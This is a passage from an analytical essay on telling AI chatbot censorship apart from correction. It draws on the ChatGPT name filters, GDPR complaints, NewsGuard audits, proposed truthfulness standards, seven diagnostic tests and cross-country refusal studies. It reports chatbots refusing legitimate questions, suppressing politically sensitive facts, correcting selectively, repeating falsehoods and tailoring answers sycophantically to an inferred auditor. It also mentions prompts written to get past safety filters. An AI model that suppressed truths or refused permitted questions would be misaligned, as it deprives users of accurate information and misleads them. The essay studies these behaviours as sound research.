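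In *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) says that many of the people on the list had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, but he doesn't extend this explanation to all six. Nobody outside OpenAI could find an obvious reason for blocking "David Mayer", or even tell which David Mayer the filter was meant for. Some users guessed that a person of that name had made a request under European privacy law. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that an update had unblocked Mayer while other names stayed blocked.

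Hood's case is the clearest. There was a standard of truth, since whether a man went to prison is a matter of record, and ChatGPT's claim was found to fail it. But the filter did not supply a better answer. An assistant corrected after the complaint would have told people that Hood reported the bribery. ChatGPT instead gave them an error, which blocked the true account of what he did along with the false one. The filter also blocked answers about anyone else named Brian Hood.

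The filter also did not change the model. Willison notes that it did not affect OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. A programmer could still ask about Hood through the API and get whatever the model produced.

So OpenAI had a reason to correct the output but blocked it instead. The block was also censorship under Messina's material interests clause if OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid a lawsuit, but not if it only wanted to stop repeating something untrue. The error message didn't indicate OpenAI's motive.

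### A wrong date of birth

In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to a regulator that ChatGPT gave a false date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that figure. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from producing the date, and he said OpenAI replied that this was impossible. According to noyb, OpenAI could filter prompts that contained his name, but this would also block all other information about him.

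The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which gives people separate rights to rectification and erasure. Rectification is the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected or incomplete data completed. Erasure is the right to have data deleted, but only on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data or never had a lawful basis for using it. The right to erasure does not apply where a company needs the data to exercise freedom of expression and information.

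Rectification works much like correction, because it assumes the data are wrong and replaces them with the right data. Erasure can also apply to accurate data, as when a person asks a company to delete their correct date of birth. The exception exists partly because people with something to hide could otherwise use the right to erasure to remove true statements about themselves.

For inaccurate data, though, the law's accuracy principle accepts either remedy, requiring companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct the data without delay. Both are easy in an ordinary database, because an employee can open the record and change 1986 to 1987, or empty the field. A language model has no such field. It produces a date from billions of numerical settings that also produce everything else it writes. According to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, noyb says OpenAI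 responded to the erasure request by saying it could not isolate and correct the false date.

ChatGPT's output would count as corrected only if it gave Schrems's right birth date or replied that it had none. A filter on his name would be neither rectification nor erasure, because it would not supply the right date or remove whatever in the model led to the wrong one. Deleting the wrong date from the model, if that were possible, might not help either, because a model with no information about a birthday can still generate a made-up one.

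OpenAI may be able to correct an output without changing the model's stored numbers, for example by having the model look things up. In March 2025 noyb brought a second complaint, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted murderer of his own two sons. The invented story included real details such as his home town and the number of his children. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, OpenAI has since updated the model to correct the story, but noyb maintains that this doesn't end the breach. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because an output can be corrected while the false association remains inside the model, and European law on personal data may require more than a correct output.

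### Did fewer refusals mean more corrections?

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests how chatbots handle false claims. For its August 2025 audit, it wrote three prompts for each of ten false claims from the news (Euronews, 2025). One was a neutral question about the claim, one was worded as if the claim were true, and one was designed to get the chatbot to spread it. Testing ten chatbots this way produced 300 replies.

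NewsGuard sorts the replies into three groups. A debunk identifies the claim as false and gives accurate information against it, which is almost the definition of a correction above. A non-response avoids the question, for example with "I can't help you with that". The remaining replies repeat the claim as fact. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the non-responses include both abstentions, in which chatbots cited the end date of their training data, and content moderation, in which chatbots would not discuss a sensitive subject.

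| Audit | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Over the year to August 2025, the chatbots' non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while debunks rose by 14 and repeated falsehoods by 17. NewsGuard (2025) reported in its headline that false information had nearly doubled, but it acknowledges that its broader "fail rate", which counts a refusal as a failure, improved from 49% to 35% over the same year. Both descriptions are right, and readers need both to understand what changed.

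NewsGuard's explanation is plausible but can't account for all of the change. It describes a trade-off in which chatbots gained access to web search, stopped declining questions about the news, and picked up falsehoods from unreliable pages. The Decoder points out that Perplexity, a chatbot built around search, debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67% of them (14 out of 30) a year later. Perplexity hadn't refused any claims in 2024, so all of its new errors replaced debunks. Averaged over ten chatbots, its errors account for between four and five of the 17 points.

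The monthly figures are a better reason for caution. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported 5% non-responses and 75% debunks. If the company had made its anniversary comparison that month, it would have found refusals down by 26 points, debunks up by 24 and falsehoods up by only two, and the obvious conclusion would have been that chatbots had learned to correct false claims. A month later falsehoods were 15 points higher, and falling refusals could account for at most five of those points. Each audit uses only ten claims, which change every month, so a few difficult ones can shift the average considerably. The June and July audits also included an eleventh chatbot. A cleaner test would put the same claims to the same chatbot with web search on and then off.

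NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, a lower rate than in August 2025 and about the same as in June 2025. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims overall.

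NPR left out the prompts that ask a chatbot to spread the claim, which makes its result a better measure of correction. A user who openly asks for a radio script built on a hoax already knows what they want, so the prompt tests content moderation, or whether the chatbot will produce harmful material on request. Including such prompts affects the scores a good deal. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), a NewsGuard audit of voice assistants, found that ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live repeated false claims in 27 of 120 tests. Nineteen of those came from the 40 prompts that asked for a fake broadcast, and eight came from the other 80, a rate of 10%. Amazon's Alexa+ scored zero, and the audit says that it "declined" every time and often explained why the claim was false. Those explanations are corrections, but the score doesn't show how many there were.

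Counting refusals and falsehoods together can mislead. Reuters' *DeepSeek’s chatbot achieves 17% accuracy, trails Western rivals in NewsGuard audit* gives DeepSeek a fail rate of 83%, but most of that came from not answering, with 53 points for vague or useless answers and 30 for repeated falsehoods.

*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, gives the most detailed criticism of NewsGuard's method. It criticises a separate NewsGuard report from March 2025 on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to infoDOCKET's summary (2025), that report found that ten chatbots repeated the network's claims 33.55% of the time. The critics object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for scoring replies, chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted replies that flagged a claim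 as disinformation together with replies that endorsed it. When the critics put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each from two countries, only 21 of 416 replies (5%) supported the false claim.

The 5% isn't directly comparable with NewsGuard's figure. The researchers sorted replies only into supporting and not supporting, so a refusal and a thorough debunking count the same. They also ran their test in late April, after the March report drew attention to the claims. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that chatbots do better once journalists have published corrections, and that its audits test claims in the month they spread. NewsGuard also defends its loaded prompts by saying that real users ask loaded questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives this some support, since its audit of six chatbots found that their accuracy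 on news was fragile when the prompt was imperfect.

The objection about scoring is harder to answer, because a reply can both correct and mislead. Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never ran it, and only in the sixth paragraph said that it could find no official confirmation. NPR called such replies "muddled" and counted them as failures. Google complained that many of the failures gave useful context and links. NPR's position is stronger here because the answer began by vouching for a hoax, though a reader who reached the sixth paragraph would be better off than one who got no warning.

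NewsGuard also sells testing services and its database of false claims to AI companies, so it profits when developers worry about its results. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes the unpublished prompts a bigger problem.

### Standards for truthful machines

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues go beyond audits and propose laws or industry rules that would hold AI systems to a minimum standard of truthfulness, which would rise as the technology improves. Systems would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as such. To judge negligence, an assessor would consider what information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject, and how much certainty the subject demands. Unlike NewsGuard's scores, this standard allows for falsehoods that nobody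 could have recognised at the time. An assistant that repeated the story about the monastery within an hour of the attack might escape blame, while one that repeated it a month later, with the fact-checks online, would not.

Adjudication bodies would apply the standard to individual statements that someone had challenged, and certification bodies would apply it to whole systems before and after release. Evans and colleagues think society can hold machines to a stricter standard than people, because machines are easier to monitor and their freedom to lie deserves less protection.

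As Evans and colleagues point out, the standard has a large gap because a system that never states anything is perfectly truthful. The standard covers what a system says and almost never requires it to disclose anything. An assistant that refuses every question about Liu Xiaobo would comply. The chatbots of August 2024 would mostly comply too, and they repeated fewer falsehoods than their successors partly because they answered fewer questions. A developer fined for falsehoods but not for silence would have good reason to make its system refuse questions again. Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to raise two probabilities, both needed for correction: that whatever a system states is true, and that it will state a truth when someone asks for it.

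They also warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness, "leading to harmful censorship and propaganda". Any such body will make mistakes, and whoever controls it can also make false rulings deliberately. Even an honest body might perpetuate its errors by treating old rulings as settled. They suggest letting AI systems put forward unconventional theories as long as they do so truthfully, limiting the weight of precedent in rulings, and making sure that rules for machines don't spread to human speech. These precautions would protect better against honest mistakes than against a government that appoints its own adjudicators.

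People can quickly start fighting over an arbiter of truth, even a private one with no power to punish, as they have over NewsGuard. Its data are already used to fine-tune AI models and build their guardrails, so its judgements affect what some chatbots will say. Newsmax, a conservative television network whose website NewsGuard rated 20 out of 100, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that NewsGuard exists to deprive conservative media of advertising "as a means of censorship". The US Federal Trade Commission investigated NewsGuard over alleged advertising boycotts, and Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026) reports that NewsGuard sued, calling the investigation retaliation for its speech. The commission later withdrew its demand for documents but left in place related restrictions on advertising agencies, according to the R Street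 Institute's *A First Amendment Win*.

If a government controlled the body that rules on disputed claims, its censorship would be harder to spot than a filter, because the rulings would look like corrections. Suppose a state body ruled that Liu Xiaobo went to prison for fraud. An assistant that complied could cite an official standard, report a finding against anyone who said otherwise, and supply a replacement answer. The reply would have the form of a correction but be false, and a user could discover this only from evidence that the state body did not control.

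## Tests that could tell suppression from correction

Rereading the reply about Liu Xiaobo's supposed fraud would not expose it as false. It helps more to ask why the rule behind the reply exists, and what the assistant would do if the facts were different or embarrassed somebody else. Seven tests are useful here, some for a single reply and others for the rule that produced it:

1. Purpose: a rule passes if its makers adopted it because the claims it covers are false or unsupported, and would have done so even if nobody found those claims dangerous, heretical or costly.
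2. Truth-sensitivity: a refusal passes if it would end once evidence showed the claim to be true.
3. Symmetry: a rule passes if it treats equally weak claims alike, whichever side they help.
4. Replacement: a reply passes if it gives a better-supported answer or admits to having none.
5. Mention: a rule passes if the assistant will still quote and discuss the claim.
6. Disclosure: a reply passes if it tells the user what the assistant withheld and the real reason.
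7. Revision: a rule passes if new evidence can change it.

For each test there is some case in which a censor passes or an honest developer fails.

### Why the rule exists

The purpose test comes closest to addressing what people want to know when they call a refusal censorship, because Messina's definition depends on the censor's grounds. But even a full and honest account of someone's purpose can be misleading.

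A hypothetical official named Marta decides what a national chatbot may say. According to the official history, the army never fired on strikers in 1931. Marta learned this at school, has only ever seen the official archive, and believes it. She bars the claim that soldiers shot forty strikers because she thinks it is false, and she is just as strict with unsupported claims about medicine and sport. Marta passes the purpose test, but the soldiers did shoot the strikers, so her decision keeps a true claim from the public.

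In *Private Speech, Public Purpose* (1996), Elena Kagan, later a Supreme Court justice, argues that much of American free speech law is best understood as a search for improper motives for restricting speech. Courts rarely learn much by asking about motives directly, because officials seldom admit to bad ones, can nearly always point to some real harm, and often don't know whether hostility to an idea swayed them. Hostility can also make a harm look bigger than it is, so an AI developer that dislikes a claim could easily call it dangerous and believe it.

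Kagan asks whether a legislature would have passed the restriction without the improper factor, rather than what it "really" wanted. This approach also suits a company, where lawyers, policy staff and raters may each have had a different reason for supporting the same rule. It would work on a less consistent Marta, too. If she were strict only with claims that contradict the official history, loyalty would partly explain her strictness, even if she never noticed.

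As Kagan reads the First Amendment, a government may not restrict an idea because it considers the idea false. But when a developer makes an AI system refuse to repeat a claim for that reason, the refusal is a correction. Courts can therefore offer a method for inferring motives from the structure of a rule, but their list of bad motives doesn't apply to developers.

Yadav and colleagues tried to infer purpose from a model's behaviour. They reduced 3,600 politically sensitive prompts to their topics and asked seven models only whether they could answer questions about those topics. Because the new prompts contained no harmful request, the researchers counted any refusal as censorship. The idea is reasonable, but the rewriting changed the task as well as the intent. A model can say that it is able to discuss a massacre and still leave out who did the shooting when someone asks. Llama 3.1 8B,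 a small model from Meta, also gave irrelevant or nonsensical output for 87% of the reduced prompts, so its apparent censorship rate of 27% is based on the few replies that remained.

### If the claim turned out to be true

Truth-sensitivity is easier to check, because an auditor can use claims already known to be true. If an assistant refuses to repeat the hammer sentence because it is false, the assistant should be willing to repeat that the hammer and the feather land together. A refusal to say that China imprisoned Liu Xiaobo fails the test, since existing evidence establishes that claim.

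A refusal can fail the test for good reasons. Suppose an assistant refuses to give a user a working bomb recipe because the bomb could kill someone. Proving that the recipe works would only strengthen the case for refusing. The test correctly shows that the refusal is not a correction, but it doesn't show that the developer is protecting a party or a product.

A rule can also pass a test as written and still serve one side. In 1798 a US Congress controlled by President John Adams's Federalist party passed the Sedition Act. The text, reproduced in the National Constitution Center's *The Alien and Sedition Acts (1798)*, provided for up to two years in prison for "false, scandalous and malicious" writings against the government, Congress or the president. Defendants could escape punishment by proving that what they wrote was true. The Act's supporters considered this defence enlightened, because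 English law did not allow it at the time.

Slack and Solomon explain in *First Amendment Teacher Guide* that the truth defence was almost useless in practice. Speakers had the burden of proof. A judge told the jury that Thomas Cooper, an editor, had to prove every detail of a pamphlet "to the marrow", but the court refused to let Cooper call President Adams as a witness. Many of the offending statements were also opinions, which nobody could prove. Matthew Lyon, a congressman, was tried for, among other things, accusing Adams of a thirst for "ridiculous pomp". He questioned one of his judges, who had dined with Adams, and the judge replied that Adams spoke with "plainness and simplicity". Lyon went to prison for four months.

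So it matters who must show that a claim is true, and to what standard. If an assistant would repeat a claim that a minister took bribes only after a court had convicted the minister, it might pass the test in theory, but in a country where courts never convict ministers, it would never have to repeat the claim.

### Equally weak claims

The Sedition Act also fails the symmetry test. It made it a crime to lie about Adams but not about the vice president, Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition. Slack and Solomon report that prosecutors brought cases against more than two dozen people, all opponents of Adams.

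An assistant could do something similar without punishing anyone, through selective correction, which means correcting real falsehoods but choosing which ones to correct by whom they hurt. Suppose a country has a Blue Party and a Green Party, and an assistant corrects false crime figures that embarrass the Greens but repeats equally false ones that embarrass the Blues. Every correction is accurate, and the assistant would stop making it if the figure turned out to be right. A user who receives a correction has no reason to complain, but the Blues do, because the assistant keeps only their opponents' record free of errors.

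The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem of selection in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul*. St. Paul had used an ordinance covering "fighting words" about race, religion and a few other subjects to charge a juvenile with burning a cross on a black family's property. The Court accepted that a city could ban all fighting words but held that it could not ban only those on chosen subjects. If the Court had objected only to the loss of speech, it should have found a broader ban worse. Kagan concludes that the Court was concerned with the city's motive, and proposes a "reversing the ideas" test: would the government have made the same decision if it had affected different ideas?

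The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) drew a similar inference about a California law on violent video games. California said it wanted to protect children, but it had not restricted other media with similar effects, such as Saturday morning cartoons. The Court called the law "wildly underinclusive" and said this raised "serious doubts" about whether the state was pursuing the interest it claimed. Likewise, if an assistant won't repeat unproven rumours about one country's laboratories but repeats equally unproven rumours about another's, its stated concern for accuracy is hard to believe.

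Passing the symmetry test proves less than failing it, because censorship can be even-handed. In *Free Speech and Non-State Censors*, Messina mentions a teacher who keeps politically controversial views out of a discussion to which they are relevant. The teacher may treat left and right alike and still be censoring the students. An assistant that refused to discuss any politician would also pass the test.

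Researchers can score symmetry by comparing pairs of replies. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), an assistant receives the same type of prompt about two related topics, one associated with the left and one with the right. A second model compares the replies, scores the bias from 0 to 2, and records its direction. This can catch soft suppression, such as a reply that dwells on a policy's drawbacks and ignores its benefits. But politically opposing topics may not be equally well supported, and an assistant that follows the evidence should then treat them differently.

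Asking a model to argue both for and against the same claim avoids that difficulty. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) describes a fact-checking system in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote passages for and against each claim. The model refused to write in support of some potentially harmful claims, including some about Donald Trump, but readily wrote against them. That might be reasonable for a claim known to be false, but it prejudges the answer in a system meant to find out whether the claim is false. The effect was small, as the overall distribution of verdicts shifted by only 4% in the version that looked for supporting evidence.

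A real asymmetry can also be hard to interpret. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked GPT-4o questions in German that assumed something false about a party's policies. They asked, for example, whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 38% of its replies. It did so more readily for the far-right AfD than for other parties, even where its answers to direct questions suggested little knowledge of the AfD's position.

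When GPT-4o clearly knew the facts, it rejected falsehoods about the left-wing party Die Linke almost as often as those about the AfD (52% against 57%), so what looks like political bias may have another cause. The model may have learned people's habit of challenging statements about controversial parties, but Lachenmaier and colleagues leave the cause open. It is also unclear which party the corrections helped, since a party may benefit when an assistant describes its policies accurately.

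### What the user gets

Replacement, mention and disclosure concern how the assistant treats the user, and revision concerns how the developer maintains its rules.

A censor can easily pass the replacement test. When someone asks Marta's chatbot about the strikers, it falsely replies that the army never fired on them and cites the official archive. The evidence Marta has supports this answer better than the claim that the army did fire.

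Whether an AI system will mention a claim matters because people often need to see a false claim to understand why it is false. Messina quotes the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought that suppressing a false opinion deprives people of the "livelier impression of truth" that comes from its collision with error. The test also gives some evidence of purpose, because someone trying to keep a fact from the public usually wants nobody to mention it.

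But there are exceptions of both kinds. Quoting a bomb recipe gives the reader the recipe, so a safety rule has to cover mention as well. Marta's ministry could print the strikers' story in a school reader under the heading "Slanders against the army" and let pupils quote and discuss it, as long as they reached the approved conclusion.

A disclosure test can't reliably tell censorship from correction, because it checks only whether an assistant gives its reason for not answering. Asked about the 1931 strike, an assistant might reply, "What a great question! I'm not the best source on that, but I'd love to help you find a good book." This hides the reason. The developer may be following a ministry's order, or it may have noticed that the model invents casualty figures and decided to keep it off the subject. Both developers fail the test, though only the first is protecting the ministry. A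 third developer could pass by having its assistant say that the ministry forbids any discussion of the strike, although that honest reply would still be censorship.

A test for disclosure has to look for more than an apology. Li and colleagues found that 2% of their requests ended in a filter error, which they describe as in some ways a "maximally bare refusal". Such an error at least shows the user that something went wrong. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of DeepSeek, also counts missing key terms and vague answers as censorship, and these give the user no such sign.

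Revising a rule shows that somebody maintains it, but the evidence behind the revision may have nothing to do with whether the claim is true. Suppose a company forbids its assistant to criticise its largest customer and reviews the ban every year in light of sales. The ban passes the revision test because new sales figures can change it. Another developer might write a fixed correction of the hammer sentence into its software and provide no way to appeal. That rule fails the test, even though the correction is right and likely to stay right.

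Replacement, disclosure and revision are mainly good practice, because a censor can adopt them and an honest developer can neglect them. Truth-sensitivity and symmetry are better evidence of the developer's purpose, and mention is much weaker evidence than either. Symmetry also matters for fairness, whatever the developer intended.

### An invented audit

An auditor can test truth-sensitivity and symmetry together by varying whether a claim is true and whether it is politically sensitive. Suppose the auditor asks each of three imaginary assistants to repeat 400 claims, 100 in each of the four resulting groups. A claim counts as "sensitive" if it concerns a subject that a government dislikes, and as "neutral" otherwise. The auditor counts every reply that doesn't repeat the claim, whether it is an error, a refusal, a change of subject or a correction. The table gives the invented results as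 percentages.

| System | False, neutral | False, sensitive | True, neutral | True, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| C | 40 | 90 | 5 | 5 |

The auditor finds the effect of falsity by subtracting the rate for true claims from the rate for false ones, separately for neutral and sensitive subjects, and averaging the two differences. The auditor finds the effect of sensitivity in the same way, subtracting the neutral rate from the sensitive rate separately for false and true claims.

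| System | Average effect of falsity | Average effect of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (85 + 85) / 2 = 85 points | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 points |
| B | (5 + 5) / 2 = 5 points | (70 + 70) / 2 = 70 points |
| C | (35 + 85) / 2 = 60 points | (50 + 0) / 2 = 25 points |

System A behaves as a corrector should. It repeats only 10% of the false claims and withholds only 5% of the true ones, and these errors look like ordinary mistakes because they are equally common on both kinds of subject. The auditor also has to read the replies, since a filter that accurately blocked false claims without correcting them could produce the same row.

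System B suppresses sensitive claims. It withholds 75% of the true ones and repeats 90% of neutral falsehoods, so it can't be acting mainly on whether a claim is true. Its 5-point effect of falsity may be due to chance, because with 100 claims per group the margin of error is about 7 points either way. These results aren't enough to tell why B suppresses, though. A responsible assistant could produce the same results if the auditor had filled the sensitive groups with bomb recipes, some working and some not.

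System C is harder to judge. It withholds only 5% of true claims on neutral and sensitive subjects alike, so a user looking for suppressed facts would find few. But it lets through 60% of neutral falsehoods and only 10% of sensitive ones. If the sensitive falsehoods all embarrass the government, C resembles the assistant that corrected false figures only on behalf of the Greens.

Checking only the claims that C declines to repeat would miss this difference, which shows up only in the falsehoods that C repeats. Of the 140 claims C declines to repeat, 130 (93%) are false. The share for A is 95%, so the two systems look almost equally careful on this measure.

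C's pattern could have an innocent explanation. Fact-checkers may write more about sensitive subjects, giving a model more corrections to learn from, or the developer may have started with the most harmful falsehoods. To check, the auditor could divide the sensitive falsehoods into those that embarrass the government and those that embarrass its opponents. If C corrects both kinds equally often, favouritism is much less likely.

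The two averages can't replace the full table. A hypothetical fourth system, D, with rates of 90, 90, 5 and 55 in the same order, would have the same average effects as C, 60 and 25 points. But D corrects falsehoods evenly and withholds more than half of the sensitive truths, so its users lose facts that C's users would get.

### Keeping the comparison fair

All four groups need the same form of request. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false statements, both alone and inside a routine task with instructions that discouraged unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the statements when they stood alone but only 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 99.0% to 68.3%. If an auditor presented the sensitive falsehoods alone and the neutral ones inside tasks, GPT-5.1 would look like a more extreme version of C, even if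 the subject matter made no difference. A model can leave a falsehood uncorrected because it is following instructions about the format of its answer.

A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, in six models. When a prompt described the asker as a conservative Republican, the models' political answers moved to the right, and the models that had leaned furthest left tended to move the most (a correlation of 0.80). Without a description, the models treated the asker as someone who expected a Democratic answer. An audit that leaves the asker undescribed may therefore partly measure the model's response to the auditor it infers. Repeating the audit with different askers would show how much this affects the results.

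The auditor should also finalize the list of sensitive subjects before seeing any replies, because otherwise it would be easy to label whatever the assistant refused as sensitive. Every claim also needs a settled answer, so the table can't include the sentence about Margaret Thatcher.

### Which tests settle the question

The answer depends on whether the question is about one reply or the rule behind it. The assistant that favours the Greens gives real corrections, but it follows a partisan rule.

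A single reply is a correction only if it passes the tests of truth-sensitivity and replacement. If the assistant would have refused even a true claim, the claim's falsity can't explain the refusal. If the reply offers neither a better answer nor an admission that the assistant lacks one, it only blocks the claim. Passing both tests is not enough, because Marta's chatbot could do so. The claim must also be false, on evidence that the rule's makers don't control. Together, these three conditions are sufficient. Disclosure, mention and revision make a correction easier to trust, but a reply can be a correction without them.

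Under Messina's definition, a rule's purpose settles whether it is censorship. A developer that admits to blocking a claim because it threatens an orthodoxy has therefore admitted to censorship. Such admissions are rare, so an outsider usually has to rely on the tests of truth-sensitivity, symmetry and mention, which provide only evidence. A rule that fails the truth-sensitivity test is not purely a correction, but it may be a safety rule. A rule may fail the symmetry test because of favouritism, uneven training text or a badly matched set of claims.

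Under American labour law, an employer may not fire someone for union activity, but few employers admit to doing so. Once a worker presents facts that suggest it happened, the employer has to prove otherwise. Kagan compares this rule to the way courts treat restrictions on speech. An auditor who found B's pattern could shift the burden of proof to the developer in the same way. If the "sensitive" claims were really instructions for making bombs, the developer could clear itself by publishing the list.

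## What comparisons across topics and countries show

Unlike the invented audit, none of the six real audits below compares true claims with false ones on the same subjects, so none can measure the effect of falsity. Instead, the researchers use the symmetry test on a large scale to look for the effect of sensitivity. They keep the request as constant as they can, change the topic, country or language, and see whether the reply changes.

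In some of the audits, researchers asked models for facts, and in others they asked for criticism. The question of who Liu Xiaobo was has a right answer, so a researcher can record both whether the model answered and whether the answer was correct. A limerick mocking the king of Thailand can't be right or wrong, so the researcher can record only whether the model wrote it.

### Questions with a right answer

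Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models came from China (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five from the United States (three GPT models and two versions of Llama 2). The questions covered events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Most models answered all the questions 100 times in Chinese and, except for Ernie Bot, in English.

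In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%.

Thirty of the questions served as a control. Pan and Xu judged them less sensitive because the questions avoided dissidents and repression. They also checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on each topic. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often than the rest, and the gap between the two groups of models shrank. If the Chinese models were simply weaker, or built for customers with different tastes, they should have refused both sets of questions about as often.

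The control is imperfect because if Baidu returns information on a topic, Chinese websites discuss it, so the Chinese models probably had more text to learn from on these thirty questions. The smaller gap is evidence against technical weakness and market demand as explanations, but it can't separate the effect of company policy from the effect of training on text that censors had already cut.

If gaps in Chinese training text caused the refusals, English prompts should produce far fewer of them. Models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American models. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a model prompted in English still draws on what it learned from Chinese text.

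Pan and Xu also marked a reply as completely inaccurate if it lacked the main parts of the right answer. DeepSeek's rate of completely inaccurate replies was about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had rates of about 8%, no worse than the GPT models. But if that figure is a share of all replies, including refusals, BaiChuan got about a fifth of the questions it attempted completely wrong.

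Some of the wrong answers disputed the question's premise. One Chinese model replied that there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, although he is a well-known one. Another reply described how China manages the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

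That last reply is hard to score. Pan and Xu treat it as a sign of censorship, while accepting that a model with sparse knowledge may make something up. Noels and colleagues, who asked about political figures in up to six languages, would have excluded it. They classed a description of the wrong person as a hallucination because they thought a company was unlikely to train its model to invent things. Hallucinations made up 8.8% of the replies they collected and refusals only 3.3%, so their method could miss a good deal of censorship if any company does prefer a false answer to a refusal. Deciding between the two readings would take a separate test of what the model knows.

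Noels and colleagues cover a wider range of companies, including two Russian ones. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia, and had very high refusal rates in Russian. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often about people born in China. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Some companies, and not only those in authoritarian countries, therefore seem especially cautious about politicians from their own country. Many of the other models showed no such pattern.

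### Repeating a fixed text

A model can't describe someone it has never heard of. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models text from Wikipedia articles. Their monitoring system, AI Watchman, reran the tests every two weeks during the summer of 2025. It used the same version of each article every time, so any change in the results had to come from the model, the company's filters or chance.

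Refusals were rare overall, at 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5 and about 2.6% for DeepSeek. But on topics heavily censored on the Chinese web, DeepSeek refused 31% of the articles, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. Lack of knowledge can't explain that gap, since each article's text was in the prompt. Language can't explain it either, because DeepSeek's rate was almost the same in English and Chinese.

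DeepSeek was also consistent. In English, only 0.2% of articles were refused in one round and repeated in another, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1. A fixed rule would produce this consistency, but a firmly trained habit could too.

Repeated monitoring can catch changes that no company has announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate on articles about abortion rose from zero to 20%. That week, Texas legislators passed a bill that would let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication.

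The rise in GPT-5's refusals came from just two articles, and its stated reason for refusing them was that they contained medical instructions or dangerous procedural details. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose soon afterwards. To check whether chance could be responsible, Dai and colleagues submitted "History of abortion" another 100 times, and GPT-4.1 refused every time. It never refused an article about skilled workers. They conclude that refusals about abortion probably increased, but they can only speculate about a link to Texas. With 52 categories, refusal rates for some will probably change in the same week as a related news story by coincidence.

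### Requests for criticism

The Thatcher request comes from a different kind of audit, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, which Meta funds through a trust, rules on disputes over posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Researchers asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the authorities in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish such criticism. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no laws against it or hardly enforce them.

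The researchers sent each request five times, in English, from Australia. They switched off the optional filters of the cloud services that hosted the models, so the results mostly reflect the models themselves. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the freer ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 27.

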